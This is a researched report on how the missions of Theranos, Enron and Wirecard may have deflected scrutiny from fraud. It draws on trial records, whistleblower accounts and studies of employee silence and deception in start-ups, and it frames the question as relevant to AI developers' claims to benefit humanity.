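# Grand corporate missions as cover for misconduct: Theranos, Enron, Wirecard and the AI developers

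## What did Theranos, Enron and Wirecard promise, and what were they doing?

Theranos was a blood-testing company in California, Enron an energy trader in Texas, and Wirecard a payments processor outside Munich. All three collapsed in fraud: Enron in 2001, Theranos in 2018 and Wirecard in 2020. Each had misled outsiders about its business for years, and for most of that time each had many admirers, who were drawn by more than money. They thought that Theranos would make blood tests cheap and nearly painless for everyone, that Enron was reinventing how companies trade, and that Wirecard would help eliminate cash and give Germany a world-class technology company.

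Theranos, Enron and Wirecard may have stayed admired for so long while deceiving people because their grand missions discouraged others from checking their claims. The missions may also have been incidental, since many honest companies describe themselves in equally lofty terms and these three happened to be lying. Which explanation is right matters beyond these companies because the leading developers of artificial intelligence now claim a very grand purpose, to benefit or protect humanity.

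In this report, a *mission narrative* is a company's repeated account of the large purpose it serves, told to staff, investors, the press and officials. The repetition matters because a statement that nobody reads cannot deflect scrutiny. *Misconduct* means fraud, deception or abuse of authority by a company's leaders. Failure, optimism and broken promises do not count on their own, however large the losses. A founder who spends ten years on a machine that never works has committed no misconduct in this sense if they told investors the truth about it.

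### Three ways a mission can cover misconduct

The word "cover" suggests a plan, but only some cases involve one. In *deliberate cover*, leaders knowingly use the mission to distract people from what they are doing. For example, a chief executive who knows that a machine gives wrong results responds to a question about its accuracy by talking about the lives it will save.

*Moral justification* means treating a harmful or dishonest act as acceptable because it serves a worthy end. The person who does this may sincerely believe the act is justified. For example, a laboratory manager might hide a failed test because they believe patients would die if the product were delayed.

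The *halo effect* leads people to judge a company trustworthy in one respect because it looks admirable in another, even if nobody intends it. An investor might skip the audited accounts because the founder so clearly wants to cure disease.

A single speech can do all of this at once, so a whole company may not fit into one category. Each category requires different evidence. Showing deliberate cover requires evidence of what a leader knew and why they brought up the mission at that moment, which usually comes from emails, recordings or testimony. Showing moral justification requires evidence that the leader believed in the goal. The leader's state of mind matters little for the halo effect, which is better studied through the investors, reporters and directors who trusted the company.

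A jury that convicts an executive of wire fraud, the US crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people of money or property, has found that the executive meant to deceive. The conviction does not establish that the executive used the company's mission to do it. Nor does it show that the executive had stopped believing in the mission, because people can believe in a goal and still lie about how close they are to it.

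### Theranos: a blood test for everyone

Elizabeth Holmes started Theranos in 2003, aged 19, after dropping out of a chemical engineering degree at Stanford. *Despotic Leadership and Ideological Manipulation at Theranos* (Tourish and Willmott, 2023) describes the device she set out to build, first named the Edison and later the miniLab, which would run hundreds of tests on a very small sample of blood from a pinprick. An ordinary blood test requires a needle in a vein, one or more tubes of blood, and a laboratory. The appeal judges who later heard the case opened their opinion with the company's promise, "one tiny drop changes everything", as quoted in *Theranos and the Sycamore Fire* (Devin's Digest, 2025), a legal blog post. According to the judges' summary, Theranos was claiming by the early 2010s that it could already run fast, accurate and affordable tests this way.

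Holmes added a moral claim to the technical one. In public talks she called access to one's own health information a basic human right, and she described a future in which nobody would have to say goodbye too soon to someone they loved. She reasoned that if tests were cheap and hardly hurt, people would take them more often, doctors would catch disease earlier, and fewer patients would die of it.

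Employees, investors and journalists heard this story, and so did shoppers after the pharmacy chain Walgreens began offering Theranos tests in some of its stores in 2013. By 2014 investors valued Theranos at about $9 billion, and in July 2015 Joe Biden, then the US vice president, toured one of its laboratories and praised it.

The device could do very little of what Holmes described. In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, alleged that Theranos's own analyser had handled about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's menu. It said Theranos ran most of the rest on commercial machines from other manufacturers, some of which Theranos staff had altered to take small samples. Holmes settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. Fortune (2025) states that the technology never worked, which is true of what Holmes promised,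 though the Edison did return results for a few kinds of test. In 2016 Theranos withdrew two years' worth of those results.

The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing doubts about Theranos's technology in October 2015, federal regulators imposed sanctions the following year, and the company closed in September 2018.

In January 2022 a federal jury in San Jose convicted Holmes of three counts of wire fraud and one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, all concerning investors. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, the people the company's mission was about, and could not agree on three further investor counts. In July 2022 a separate jury convicted Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president and for years Holmes's partner, on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients.

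Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and both appealed. In February 2025, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *USA v. Holmes* (2025) to uphold the convictions, the sentences and an order to repay $452 million. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the opinion, called the single-drop promise a "mirage", as CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes* reported. In December 2025 the same court refused Balwani a rehearing and issued an amended opinion that still upheld both sets of convictions. Balwani petitioned the US Supreme Court in May 2026. According to Berg (2026), in *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*, he argues that the appeals court applied the wrong doctrine to his complaint that prosecutors had left investors' false testimony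 uncorrected.

On 26 March 2026 Judge Davila cut Holmes's sentence from 135 months to 123, under a newer sentencing rule that favours first offenders who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Prosecutors argued that losses of more than $450 million among 12 investors were substantial on any reading. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) quotes the order at length. In it, the judge held that hardship depends on the victim's own finances. The investors in the relevant funding rounds had each declared in writing that they could lose the whole sum without impairing their financial condition. One investor reported losing nearly 15 percent of his net worth, but the judge did not think that this alone established hardship. The reduction does not affect the verdict, and Davila wrote that it "does not diminish the enormity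 of Holmes's crimes".

Holmes has also asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence, and the Justice Department still listed the request as pending in January 2026 (ABC News, 2026). In September 2026 the authorities told her victims that she would move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027 (Lindsay, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*, 2026). Days later, Holmes wrote in a message that she was fighting to prove her innocence (quoted in TMZ, *Elizabeth Holmes Says She's Fighting to Prove Her Innocence*, 2026).

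Tourish and Willmott come close to saying that the mission was deliberate cover. They contend that Theranos subjected its employees to "putatively noble belief systems" that "masked ignoble ends". But they also write that leaders invoke the nobility of a goal to justify intimidation, deception and secrecy. Justifying is different from masking, because a leader can justify a lie to herself without deceiving herself about the goal. Their study draws on public material about a company they picked because it was extreme. It is good evidence that lofty ideals and deceit can coexist in a company, but weaker evidence of what Holmes privately believed.

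Her conduct since the trial also doesn't settle whether she believed in the mission. Prosecutors told Judge Davila that Holmes still tells national media outlets she plans to return to healthcare technology, and that she has been advising her current partner on raising money for a start-up with a diagnostic device. Someone who had used the mission only as cover might have dropped it by now, but a prisoner who wants clemency has good reason to keep it up. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Holmes began with a goal she believed in and little grasp of the biochemistry, and that the misconduct started when she told investors the technology already worked.

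### Enron: the world's leading company

Enron began in 1985, when two gas pipeline companies merged, and Kenneth Lay ran it for nearly all of its life. During the 1990s Jeffrey Skilling, a former management consultant who became chief executive in 2001, turned it towards trading. Enron bought and sold contracts for gas and electricity, and later for space on fibre-optic cables, much as a bank trades bonds.

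Around the time of its annual report for 2000, Enron displayed its mission on a huge banner over the entrance to its Houston headquarters, which read "From the world's leading energy company to the world's leading company". In the report, Enron forecast that wholesale gas and power in North America, Europe and Japan would grow from a $660 billion market to a $1.7 trillion one, and that retail energy services in the United States and Europe could grow from $180 billion to $765 billion. Broadband would grow more than eightyfold within five years, from $17 billion to $1.4 trillion. Enron added these forecasts together and called the total, $3.9 trillion, an opportunity for Enron. By the company's own figures, those markets were then worth about $857 billion, and Enron had only a share of them.

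Enron's staff walked in under the banner, and its shareholders and stock analysts received the report. The business press was, if anything, more enthusiastic than the company. *Fortune* named Enron America's most innovative large company for six years in a row, up to 2001.

While making these forecasts, Enron was hiding debt and reporting profits it had not made. It did much of this through partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, some of which its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran. In November 2001 the company corrected its accounts back to 1997, cutting its reported profits by nearly $600 million. On 2 December 2001, less than a year into its five-year broadband forecast, it filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

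Fastow pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy in 2004. Skilling and Lay went to trial together in Houston, and the jury convicted both on 25 May 2006. It found Skilling guilty on 19 counts (conspiracy, securities fraud, false statements to auditors and one count of insider trading) and acquitted him on nine other insider-trading counts. The judge sentenced him to a little over 24 years. In 2010 the US Supreme Court rejected one theory behind the conspiracy charge, that Skilling had deprived Enron of his "honest services", because it held that the offence covers only bribes and kickbacks. A lower court then ruled that the error had not affected the verdict, so all 19 convictions stood. In 2013 the judge reduced the sentence to 14 years under an agreement in which Skilling gave up further appeals. He left custody in 2019.

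Lay's case ended differently. The jury convicted him on all six counts before it, and the judge, sitting without a jury, convicted him on four more that concerned his personal banking. Lay died on 5 July 2006, before he could be sentenced or appeal. Under a rule that applied in that court, a conviction lapses when a defendant dies before a higher court can review it, so in October 2006 the judge vacated Lay's convictions and dismissed the indictment. The order left Lay with no conviction in law, but it did not acquit him or cast doubt on the evidence.

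### Wirecard: the end of cash

Wirecard processed electronic payments for merchants, collecting money from a shopper's card and passing it on to the seller for a fee. Markus Braun, an Austrian with a background in computing, ran the company from 2002. He said that almost all payments worldwide would eventually be digital instead of cash, and that Wirecard would supply the technology. In press releases, the company called itself one of the world's fastest-growing digital platforms for financial commerce. In 2018 Braun published "Vision 2025", whose targets included yearly revenue of more than €10 billion.

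It was mostly newspapers and politicians, rather than Wirecard itself, who called the company a national champion. Germany had strong carmakers and engineering firms but few large young technology companies, and Wirecard, based in a Munich suburb, was one. In September 2018 it replaced Commerzbank, a bank founded in 1870, in the DAX, the index of Germany's biggest listed companies. By then its market value had passed Deutsche Bank's. Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke in support of Wirecard on a trip to China in 2019, and German officials sided with the company when outsiders questioned its accounts.

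Wirecard's actual business centred on processing payments for pornography and online gambling sites, according to Moechel (2026) in *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. The company also reported enormous revenue from a business that may never have existed, in which firms in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which it called third-party partners, supposedly processed card payments in Asia on its behalf. The proceeds were supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia.

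On 18 June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion in cash was missing from those accounts. A week later it was insolvent. The financial documents for the bank accounts turned out to be forgeries, and by Moechel's figures about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion in share value. In 2022 a civil court in Munich declared the company's annual accounts for 2017 and 2018 void, but it did not decide who had falsified them.

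The criminal court has yet to answer that question. Braun and two other former managers have been on trial in Munich since December 2022. Prosecutors allege that the defendants invented billions of euros in revenue over several years and falsified the balance sheets. The charges are organised commercial fraud, false accounting, market manipulation and breach of trust, and a conviction could bring up to 15 years in prison. Moechel reports that, for sentencing purposes, the judges are working with a loss of at least €747 million, far below the shareholders' total.

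Braun denies the charges. He says the partner business was real and profitable, and that a group around Jan Marsalek, the board member who fled in 2020 and has since been in hiding in Russia, diverted the proceeds without his knowledge. Braun counts Oliver Bellenhaus, Wirecard's former representative in Dubai, among that group. Bellenhaus, a co-defendant, has become the prosecution's main witness and has confirmed the main points of the indictment. His testimony is serious evidence, but he faces the same charges and can hope for a lighter sentence.

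On 14 September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, called Braun's version of events "speculation", the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports. Födisch said the court had investigated at length and had found no indication that the partner business existed or that anyone had embezzled money from it. He added that Braun's theory was internally inconsistent. The judges also formally notified the three defendants that, if it convicts them, the court may confiscate what each earned from the scheme, which in Braun's case is almost €39 million.

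These remarks make a conviction look likely, but Braun's guilt remains an allegation until the court rules. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports that at the start of December 2026 the prosecutors had not yet said what sentences they wanted, and that Braun planned to speak for an entire day of the hearing before the judges decide. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court has set 14 January 2027 for its judgment, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

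The verdict bears on whether Braun used Wirecard's mission as deliberate cover. If his defence were true, he would have been deceived himself, even though he told the story most often, and could not have been using it that way. If the prosecutors are right, he knew that the business behind the story was largely invented. Even then, someone would have to show that he promoted a cashless future to keep people from examining the accounts, because he could also have believed in it. Cash use has in fact been falling in much of the world, so that prediction has held up better than Enron's broadband forecast.

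### Moral missions and other kinds

Only Theranos had a higher purpose in the ordinary sense of the phrase, though all three companies are commonly said to have hidden behind one. A simple test is to ask who would be better off if the mission succeeded. If Theranos had succeeded, patients would have benefited, including many who would never buy a share or work for the company. Enron's aim of becoming the world's leading company was a claim to greatness, which a person can admire without thinking it good, and achieving it would mainly have benefited Enron.

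Wirecard's mission is harder to classify. Quick and cheap digital payments are useful to shops and their customers, but nobody thought of Braun as a humanitarian. People admired the company's technology, and in Germany they also admired it for being German. Its mission was a claim to technological and national importance. Such a claim can win government support that a claim to greatness like Enron's would not, because a minister has much more reason to want a home-grown technology company than to care whether a Houston trading firm leads the world.

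The categories overlap a little. Skilling said publicly in 2001 that Enron was on the side of the angels because it was fighting entrenched monopolies on behalf of open markets, and he may well have meant it. Executives in almost any business can find some public benefit in what they sell. But Enron's banner was about size and rank, and the public benefit was a supporting argument, made when people attacked the company over electricity prices.

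This difference limits what the three cases can show together. Moral justification requires a goal that seems important enough to lie for. A blood test that saves lives is such a goal, so a Theranos executive could easily have used it to excuse a false statement. Wanting to become the world's leading company excuses very little, even to the the person who offers it as an excuse. Deliberate cover and the halo effect are more plausible mechanisms for Enron and Wirecard, because both can work with any kind of admiration. If investors trusted all three companies too easily, the common cause was presumably that the companies were impressive, and apparent virtue contributed in one case at most. AI developers that promise to benefit humanity are making the same kind of claim as Theranos, so it is the only one of the three that offers a close precedent for moral justification.

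Theranos misled people about how many tests its machine could run, Enron about how much it owed, and Wirecard about whether there was money in a bank in Asia. The missions themselves were not lies, since cheap blood tests remain a good idea, a company may try to lead the world, and cash may yet disappear.

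## How does a mission keep employees from objecting?

Employees usually know about a company's misconduct before outsiders do. At Theranos, laboratory staff could see which machines ran the blood tests and how often the results were wrong, well before newspapers reported it. Some objected, but many more stayed quiet, at least for a while. Researchers who have studied the company think its mission narrative was part of the reason.

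One explanation is that a mission attracts people who want meaningful work, and they look to the founder to tell them what the mission requires. Doubting the founder then seems disloyal to the cause, so when people notice something wrong, they tell themselves it is temporary. Eventually they find this excuse less convincing, but by then leaving would feel like a betrayal. Most of the direct evidence for this account comes from Theranos, and it is stronger for the early steps than for the last one.

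### How belief turns into excuses

Erika Cheung joined Theranos as a laboratory associate in October 2013, aged 22 and just out of university. She later testified that she had turned down other job offers because Holmes's charisma dazzled her, according to The Irish Times' *Theranos whistleblower testifies she was alarmed by company's blood tests*. She also said there was "something very powerful" about the aim of making health care accessible and affordable, in an interview republished as KQED's *Theranos Whistleblower Erika Cheung Thinks Elizabeth Holmes Should Spend Years in Prison*. Tourish and Willmott quote her as saying she was "super sold on the vision" and "totally drank the Kool-Aid".

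Tyler Shultz, who became Erika Cheung's friend and fellow whistleblower, first met Holmes over lunch at the home of his grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. The mission impressed him so much that after an internship at the company in 2013 he changed his degree from engineering to biology, according to *The Theranos Whistleblower*, a teaching case by Skeet, Lee and Cabral. An honest company with the same aim would have attracted both him and Cheung.

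New recruits then depended on Holmes for information as well as for a sense of why the work mattered. When Cheung asked at her job interview what technology Theranos used, Holmes said that it was a trade secret until she joined. Managers kept departments apart, and even senior staff could lose access to evidence. *Startup Ethics* (McGinn, 2022) describes how Adam Rosendorff, the doctor who directed the clinical laboratory, remained responsible for its work after the company had stopped showing him its quality-control data. Someone in that position has to take the founder's word for a lot.

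In 2014, after several resignations and dismissals, Holmes told a staff meeting that she was building a religion and that anyone who did not believe in it should leave. Tourish and Willmott take the episode from *Bad Blood*, the 2018 book by John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company. Sam Altman, who later co-founded OpenAI, wrote approvingly in 2013 that the most successful founders want to create something closer to a religion than a company.

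Managers took the same line in private conversations, answering technical concerns by questioning the employee's commitment. Ana Arriola, a designer, thought an early Theranos device was unreliable and asked Holmes to pause a pilot study in which terminally ill cancer patients were using it at home. Holmes refused and told her to think about whether Theranos was the right place for her. Years later, when Cheung went to Balwani, the company's president, about failed quality checks, he told her to decide whether she wanted to work there.

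Problems were also easy to excuse, because developing a new device involves a lot of failure. Cheung started in research and development, where she regarded failed tests as normal. About a month later, samples began to arrive from patients at a Walgreens store in Palo Alto. Before running a patient's vitamin D test, she checked the Edison with a sample whose vitamin D level the laboratory already knew. The machine failed the check twice, meaning that each reading was more than two standard deviations from the known value. A colleague from research and development then deleted two data points as outliers, ran the patient's sample and sent out the result. At Holmes's trial, Cheung testified that staff often did this, and that nobody at Theranos had defined what an outlier was.

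Deleting a bad reading does little harm when everyone knows the device is a prototype that doesn't work yet, but it is dangerous once a doctor is going to act on the result. Nobody at Theranos announced that the rules had changed, and the people around Cheung carried on as before. The Whistleblowers Blog's *HBO documentary features Theranos whistleblowers* reports that she wondered whether she was missing something, since so many talented colleagues seemed untroubled.

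### Condoning and condemning

The most detailed research on how Theranos employees made up their minds about the fraud is *A Fish Rots from the Head Down*, which Janine Crivelli, Manuel Hess, Dean Shepherd and Joakim Wincent published in the *Journal of Management* in May 2026. They followed the company over 15 years through court testimony, internal emails, private messages, interviews and press reports. They found that employees usually went back and forth between condoning and condemning the fraud, rather than deciding once to support or reject it. The study calls this a "fluctuating moral evaluation process".

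*A fish rots from the head down* (2026), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, describes what led Theranos employees to excuse misconduct or to condemn it. Employees played down the possible harm, accepted workarounds as temporary and assured one another that the mission required them. As technical failures, secrecy and misleading claims piled up, doubts became harder to put aside. Intimidation worked at first, but it also eroded trust in Holmes and over time pushed some employees towards condemning what they had excused. Those who came to condemn it might save evidence, resign or report the company.

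Tourish and Willmott had conjectured something similar. They suggest that many employees neither fully believed nor fully disbelieved in Holmes's "religion", and may have switched between the two without quite noticing. Crivelli and her colleagues have better evidence for this, because emails and private messages show what people thought at the time more reliably than interviews given after the scandal, which are limited to what people are willing to remember. But both studies concern the same company and draw on some of the same public history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they covered different frauds.

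It is hard to tell from one company how much the mission led employees to excuse misconduct. Employees at a start-up with no moral purpose might also call a faulty product a temporary setback, if only to keep their jobs. The fullest records also come from witnesses and whistleblowers, who are probably not typical employees because they ended up speaking.

If people really did go back and forth, the mission probably delayed objections more than it prevented them. Even a delay could be very valuable to the company. According to Skeet and colleagues, Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015. By the middle of that period, Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff had all seen enough to worry them.

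### The "cultic" start-up

The last step, in which leaving feels like betrayal, comes mainly from theory. James Bort and Johan Wiklund, two scholars of entrepreneurship, set it out in 2026. Bort and Wiklund, in *A conceptualization of the cultic start-up*, start from the fact that passionate founders, stirring stories and long hours are common in perfectly healthy young companies. They then ask what makes a few such companies resemble cults, and name four conditions:

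- *Unmediated charismatic authority*: early employees, investors and the founder's own doubts no longer moderate what the founder says, and disagreement counts as a lack of commitment.
- *Insulated power structure*: nobody has the standing, information or protection to mount a credible challenge to the founder.
- *Mission as doctrine*: staff have to subscribe to a closed set of beliefs, where an ordinary start-up would invite them to share a hope, and anyone who doesn't fully embrace the mission is an obstacle to it.
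- *Totalizing entrainment*: employees align their routines, beliefs and friendships with the company until they can no longer judge it from the outside.

According to Bort and Wiklund, these conditions disable four mechanisms that normally help a company correct itself. The first two are dissent and exit, meaning that staff can say when something is wrong or leave if they dislike what they see. Staff also have external reference points, such as friends or professional standards, against which to judge the company, and lateral communication, which lets them compare notes with colleagues without going through the boss. The four conditions strengthen one another. For example, an employee with no friends outside work has fewer people to ask whether the founder is making sense.

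Bort and Wiklund argue that employees who have built their identity around such a company experience leaving as a kind of self-betrayal. Money can also keep them there, because start-ups often pay low salaries and make up the difference in share options, which employees lose if they quit early. Bort and Wiklund also think that these companies and their staff find each other, because anxious or lonely young adults, many of them without a religion, want the certainty and belonging that a cultic start-up offers.

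Bort and Wiklund's paper is conceptual and uses no data. It is also somewhat circular. They call a start-up cultic when its features close off the ways it could correct itself, so cultic start-ups correct themselves badly by definition. Researchers would need to test whether a grand mission tends to produce that condition, and how often.

Theranos fits parts of the framework well. Holmes's "religion" speech is a very clear example of mission as doctrine, and keeping departments apart made it harder for colleagues to share what they knew. The part about exit fits much less well, because people often left. Cheung stayed for about six months and Shultz for eight. Both were in their early twenties and had been thrilled by the mission, which makes them look like the recruits whom Bort and Wiklund consider least able to see through such a company, but they saw through it quickly. Perhaps they had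 not been there long enough for leaving to be painful. But Surekha Gangakhedkar, the manager of assay systems, resigned after four years when she could not persuade Holmes to delay the launch in Walgreens stores.

These departures may even have been convenient for Holmes. A scientist who resigned in protest could no longer raise objections at meetings. Resignations correct a company only if someone with power over it learns why people left, and confidentiality agreements discouraged former staff from telling anyone else.

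### Belief or fear?

Theranos watched its employees closely. Balwani checked the security logs every day to see when people came and went. Cameras were everywhere, with dark covers so that nobody could tell where they pointed, and an alarm went off if two people entered a laboratory together. Tourish and Willmott, who report all this, recognize that it is a problem for any account based on belief. If everyone had been as devoted as they claimed, the company would not have needed such controls.

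The surveillance is a good objection, but it shows only that belief in the mission was incomplete. Surveillance targets the minority who might talk, and one person with documents can reveal what several hundred others keep quiet about. Fear of rivals may also have been a motive. In the interview that KQED republished, Cheung described Holmes as extremely paranoid that big diagnostics companies would come after her and destroy her technology. The mission probably also made the controls easier to accept, because employees who thought they were about to transform medicine could see why a rival might want to stop them.

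Belief also depended on where people worked. Shultz said that Holmes "was a goddess" in the carpeted offices, while in the tiled laboratory, where he worked, "nothing works" and "everything is a lie". NPR (2022) quotes him as saying that it was an "open secret" inside the company that the technology did not exist. This is one man's description, and he may have exaggerated the contrast, but it makes sense. Both groups had heard the same story, but office staff had seen very little of the machines, while laboratory staff had watched the Edison fail.

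The mission seems to have worked best on people who had no way to check its claims. It cannot have kept the laboratory quiet by persuading all of its staff that the Edison worked. Some may have believed that it would work soon, and others had seen what happened to people who complained. Columbia Business School reports that on Shultz's first day, he saw Holmes have a screaming match with a manager, who then lost his job.

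McGinn collected ten cases of Theranos scientists and engineers who acted on their concerns, nearly all of which involved risks to patients. Eight took their concerns to an executive or manager with the power to act, and eight resigned. Balwani fired another, a laboratory scientist called Diana Dupuy, after she documented a colleague's violations of laboratory rules. Only four gave evidence to outsiders, all after resigning. McGinn chose these people because they had behaved responsibly, and he relied heavily on Carreyrou's book, so the cases don't show what share of the workforce objected. They do suggest that staff found it much easier to object inside the company than to be heard outside it.

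### Enron and Wirecard

Enron's employees kept quiet even though the company had no sick patients to invoke, so it is a useful check on how much a moral mission adds. *Charismatic leadership and corporate cultism at Enron*, by Dennis Tourish, who later co-wrote the Theranos study, and Naheed Vatcha, argues that the company had much in common with a cult, beginning with the way it hired. After a first interview, candidates came to Houston for a "Super Saturday", on which eight people interviewed them in succession for 50 minutes each, with one ten-minute break. Those who got through heard constantly that they were the brightest and best in the world. Tourish and Vatcha think the ordeal itself increased loyalty, because people tend to value a group more highly when they have suffered to join it.

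Twice a year, a committee at Enron graded every employee on ten criteria, a system staff called "rank and yank". Those in the bottom group, about 15 percent of the workforce, had until the next review to improve, and most soon left. Since somebody always had to be at the bottom, employees had a reason to mark one another down. Managers could also use the grades to punish anyone who asked awkward questions. People who queried the accounts could expect to lose a bonus or be moved to another job. One former senior manager described an unwritten rule of "no bad news".

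Belief in the mission was real at Enron too. In 1997 an advertising agency interviewed employees and concluded that they were "believers" who trusted Lay and Skilling and thought they were doing good by opening up new markets. But Enron also paid so well that Houston's luxury car dealers used to bring their cars to the office at bonus time. Employees who wanted the bonus and feared the ranking would have kept quiet even without a mission, so it is difficult to say how much their belief kept them from objecting.

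Tourish and Vatcha acknowledge that Enron's pay does not fit their comparison with cults, whose members usually give their money away. They point out that most employees lost their retirement savings when Enron collapsed, but nobody had joined expecting that. They also rely on books by disillusioned former staff, and some of what they describe is ordinary in ambitious firms. One of their sources compares the atmosphere with that of a top law firm, where young associates will do almost anything to become partners. The ranking and the bonuses seem to deserve more of the blame than the mission.

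At Wirecard, most employees probably had nothing to object to. Many of its thousands of staff processed real payments for real merchants, and few dealt with the third-party partners whose revenue prosecutors call fictitious. If that business was invented, anyone who knew would have been helping to invent it, and their own involvement would have been a much stronger reason to stay silent than enthusiasm for digital payments.

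Divided knowledge probably explains more of the silence at Wirecard than belief in the mission does. Pav Gill, who became the company's senior lawyer for the Asia-Pacific region in 2017, learned of the suspected fraud because colleagues in Singapore came to him in 2018 and alleged that a finance manager had been teaching staff to fake transactions. He helped to start an internal investigation and brought in an outside law firm. By his account, Marsalek then took control of the matter, and executives forced Gill out later that year. Gill describes the obstacles as secrecy and pressure from above, and hardly mentions the dream of a cashless world.

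### Why some people reported

A mission can also give employees a reason to speak up. Someone who joins a company to help patients has a strong motive to object when it starts to endanger them.

Cheung is the clearest example. She has said that her "only agenda" was to get Theranos to stop processing patients' samples. Her later account of her motives deserves some caution, but it matches what she did while she worked there. When the company cleared the Edison to test for hepatitis C, although the chemicals had expired and the machines were overdue for recalibration, she refused to run a patient's sample on it and used a commercial kit instead. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Theranos whistle-blower tells of being star-struck by Holmes*, she also told the FBI that she had warned Balwani that hiding inaccurate results could threaten patients' health, and that she quit after he belittled her.

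Cheung testified at Holmes's trial that colleagues, managers, a top executive and a board member had all rebuffed her, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. She resigned in April 2014 but did not email the federal laboratory regulator until September 2015. Her email led to a surprise inspection, and the regulator later barred Theranos from running a laboratory. At Balwani's trial, she gave a broader reason for reporting, saying that people needed to see "the truth of what was happening behind closed doors", according to Dark Daily.

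Shultz's motives were more mixed. He had worked on the Edison's syphilis test, which caught 65 percent of infected samples in its first run and 80 percent in the second. Theranos's official report on the test gave the figure as 95 percent. Shultz worked out that 35 of every 100 infected people could be told they were healthy and would then infect others. He took his concerns to Holmes, and he wrote under a false name to New York State's health department about how Theranos handled the samples that agencies send to test a laboratory's accuracy. An official replied that the practice he described was a form of cheating.

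Tyler Shultz was also thinking of his grandfather, George Shultz, who took Holmes's side. *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016), KFF Health News' summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, says he wanted to protect both patients' health and his grandfather's reputation. Ann Skeet, an ethicist who interviewed him, puts more weight on the family. She writes in *A Conversation with Theranos Whistleblower Tyler Shultz* that she believes he exposed the fraud out of love for his grandfather, so that the older man could see it. The relationship may also have held him back, since Tyler Shultz now wishes he had gone straight to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

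Theranos's mission only partly explains this. Rosendorff, who also spoke to Carreyrou, appealed to the Hippocratic oath, which he had taken as a doctor long before he met Holmes. Cheung and Shultz had both studied biology and knew what a false test result could do. Still, the mission had helped attract such people to Theranos, and it gave them a standard by which to judge the company. It also made it hard for Holmes to tell a laboratory scientist that patients' safety didn't matter.

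Enron's aim of becoming the world's leading company offered no such standard. Sherron Watkins, an executive who worked for Fastow, the finance chief, wrote to Lay in August 2001, warning that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She was trying to save Enron, and she openly said that a scandal would also make her own years there worthless on a résumé. Tourish and Vatcha, who draw on Watkins's published account, write that within days Lay asked the company's lawyers whether he could fire her. They call her approach one of the most notable acts of resistance on record at Enron, but say it had almost no effect.

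Gill's reasons were different. Investigating suspected fraud was part of his job, and he kept copies of the evidence when he left. He has said that Wirecard kept harassing him afterwards and that his mother, worried about him, was the first to write to journalists.

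## How does a promise about the future become a false statement?

Founders have to talk about things that do not exist yet, because few people would fund or join a new company otherwise. In Theranos's early years, Holmes promised that it would run a full range of tests on a drop of blood. By late 2013 she was falsely telling investors that it already could. A mission probably makes it easier to go from promising something to claiming to have it, since someone who is sure that a product will soon exist may see little harm in saying that it exists now.

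### From "we will" to "we have"

*Dominant Deceptions*, a study in *Organization Science*, uses several years of qualitative research to follow this change inside one promising company in a new industry. The business-school researchers Cohen Mohliver, Karp and Zuzul had presented an earlier version based on two start-ups, which they observed separately over long periods. They had not set out to study deception, but they found founders, managers and employees deceiving outsiders and one another about what the companies could do.

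In the published account, the process begins when a founder describes a distant future and others take this as a sign of unusual foresight. Employees who run the company's operations then have to turn the vision into specific targets and measurements. Some of these are achievable, but others are so far out of reach that it is hard to say whether quoting them is ambitious or dishonest. As people inside and outside the company demand evidence of progress, employees start to present targets as achievements, saying "we have" instead of "we will". They put the claims into presentations and on the website, and colleagues repeat them from there. The account calls the result a dominant deception, a specific false claim about the present or past that people across the company deliberately reproduce.

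Suppose a founder says her batteries will free the world from oil. An engineer turns this into a target of 10,000 charging cycles. When a customer asks how long the battery lasts, a salesperson who has no other figure writes "10,000 cycles" on a slide. A year later the figure is on the website, and new employees have no reason to suspect that nobody measured it.

The researchers propose that three conditions keep this process going:

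- *Visionary attribution*: people believe that the founder can see the future better than they can.
- *Interpretive flexibility*: the technology is new enough that a claim about it can plausibly mean several things.
- *Moral justification*: people present the deception as serving a higher mission.

A mission narrative supplies the moral justification and probably adds to the founder's reputation for foresight. It adds much less interpretive flexibility, which depends mostly on the product. For example, a company with a mission to house the poor using cheaper bricks would still find it hard to be vague about whether the bricks existed.

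The study also makes blame harder to assign, because it describes a change so gradual, and spread over so many people, that it became visible only in retrospect. In the earlier version, though, Cohen Mohliver and colleagues write that members of the start-ups were open about deception and experimented with it. If so, at least some of them could have recognised it at the time. Evidence from one or two companies can show that the process happens, but not how common it is or whether it usually ends in fraud.

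Garud, Snihur and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Entrepreneurial Framing*, put more of the responsibility on the founder. Their theoretical model draws on a finding from psychology that people think about distant events in abstract terms and about near ones in concrete detail. At the start, backers will accept a vague description of the future. Later, they want details in exchange for their continued support, and by then the founder knows how far the product falls short. Garud and his colleagues argue that this gap between expectations and reality can lead the founder to deceive people. If the gap persists, the founder may promise to meet even harder goals to keep support, and then need further deception to cover those promises.

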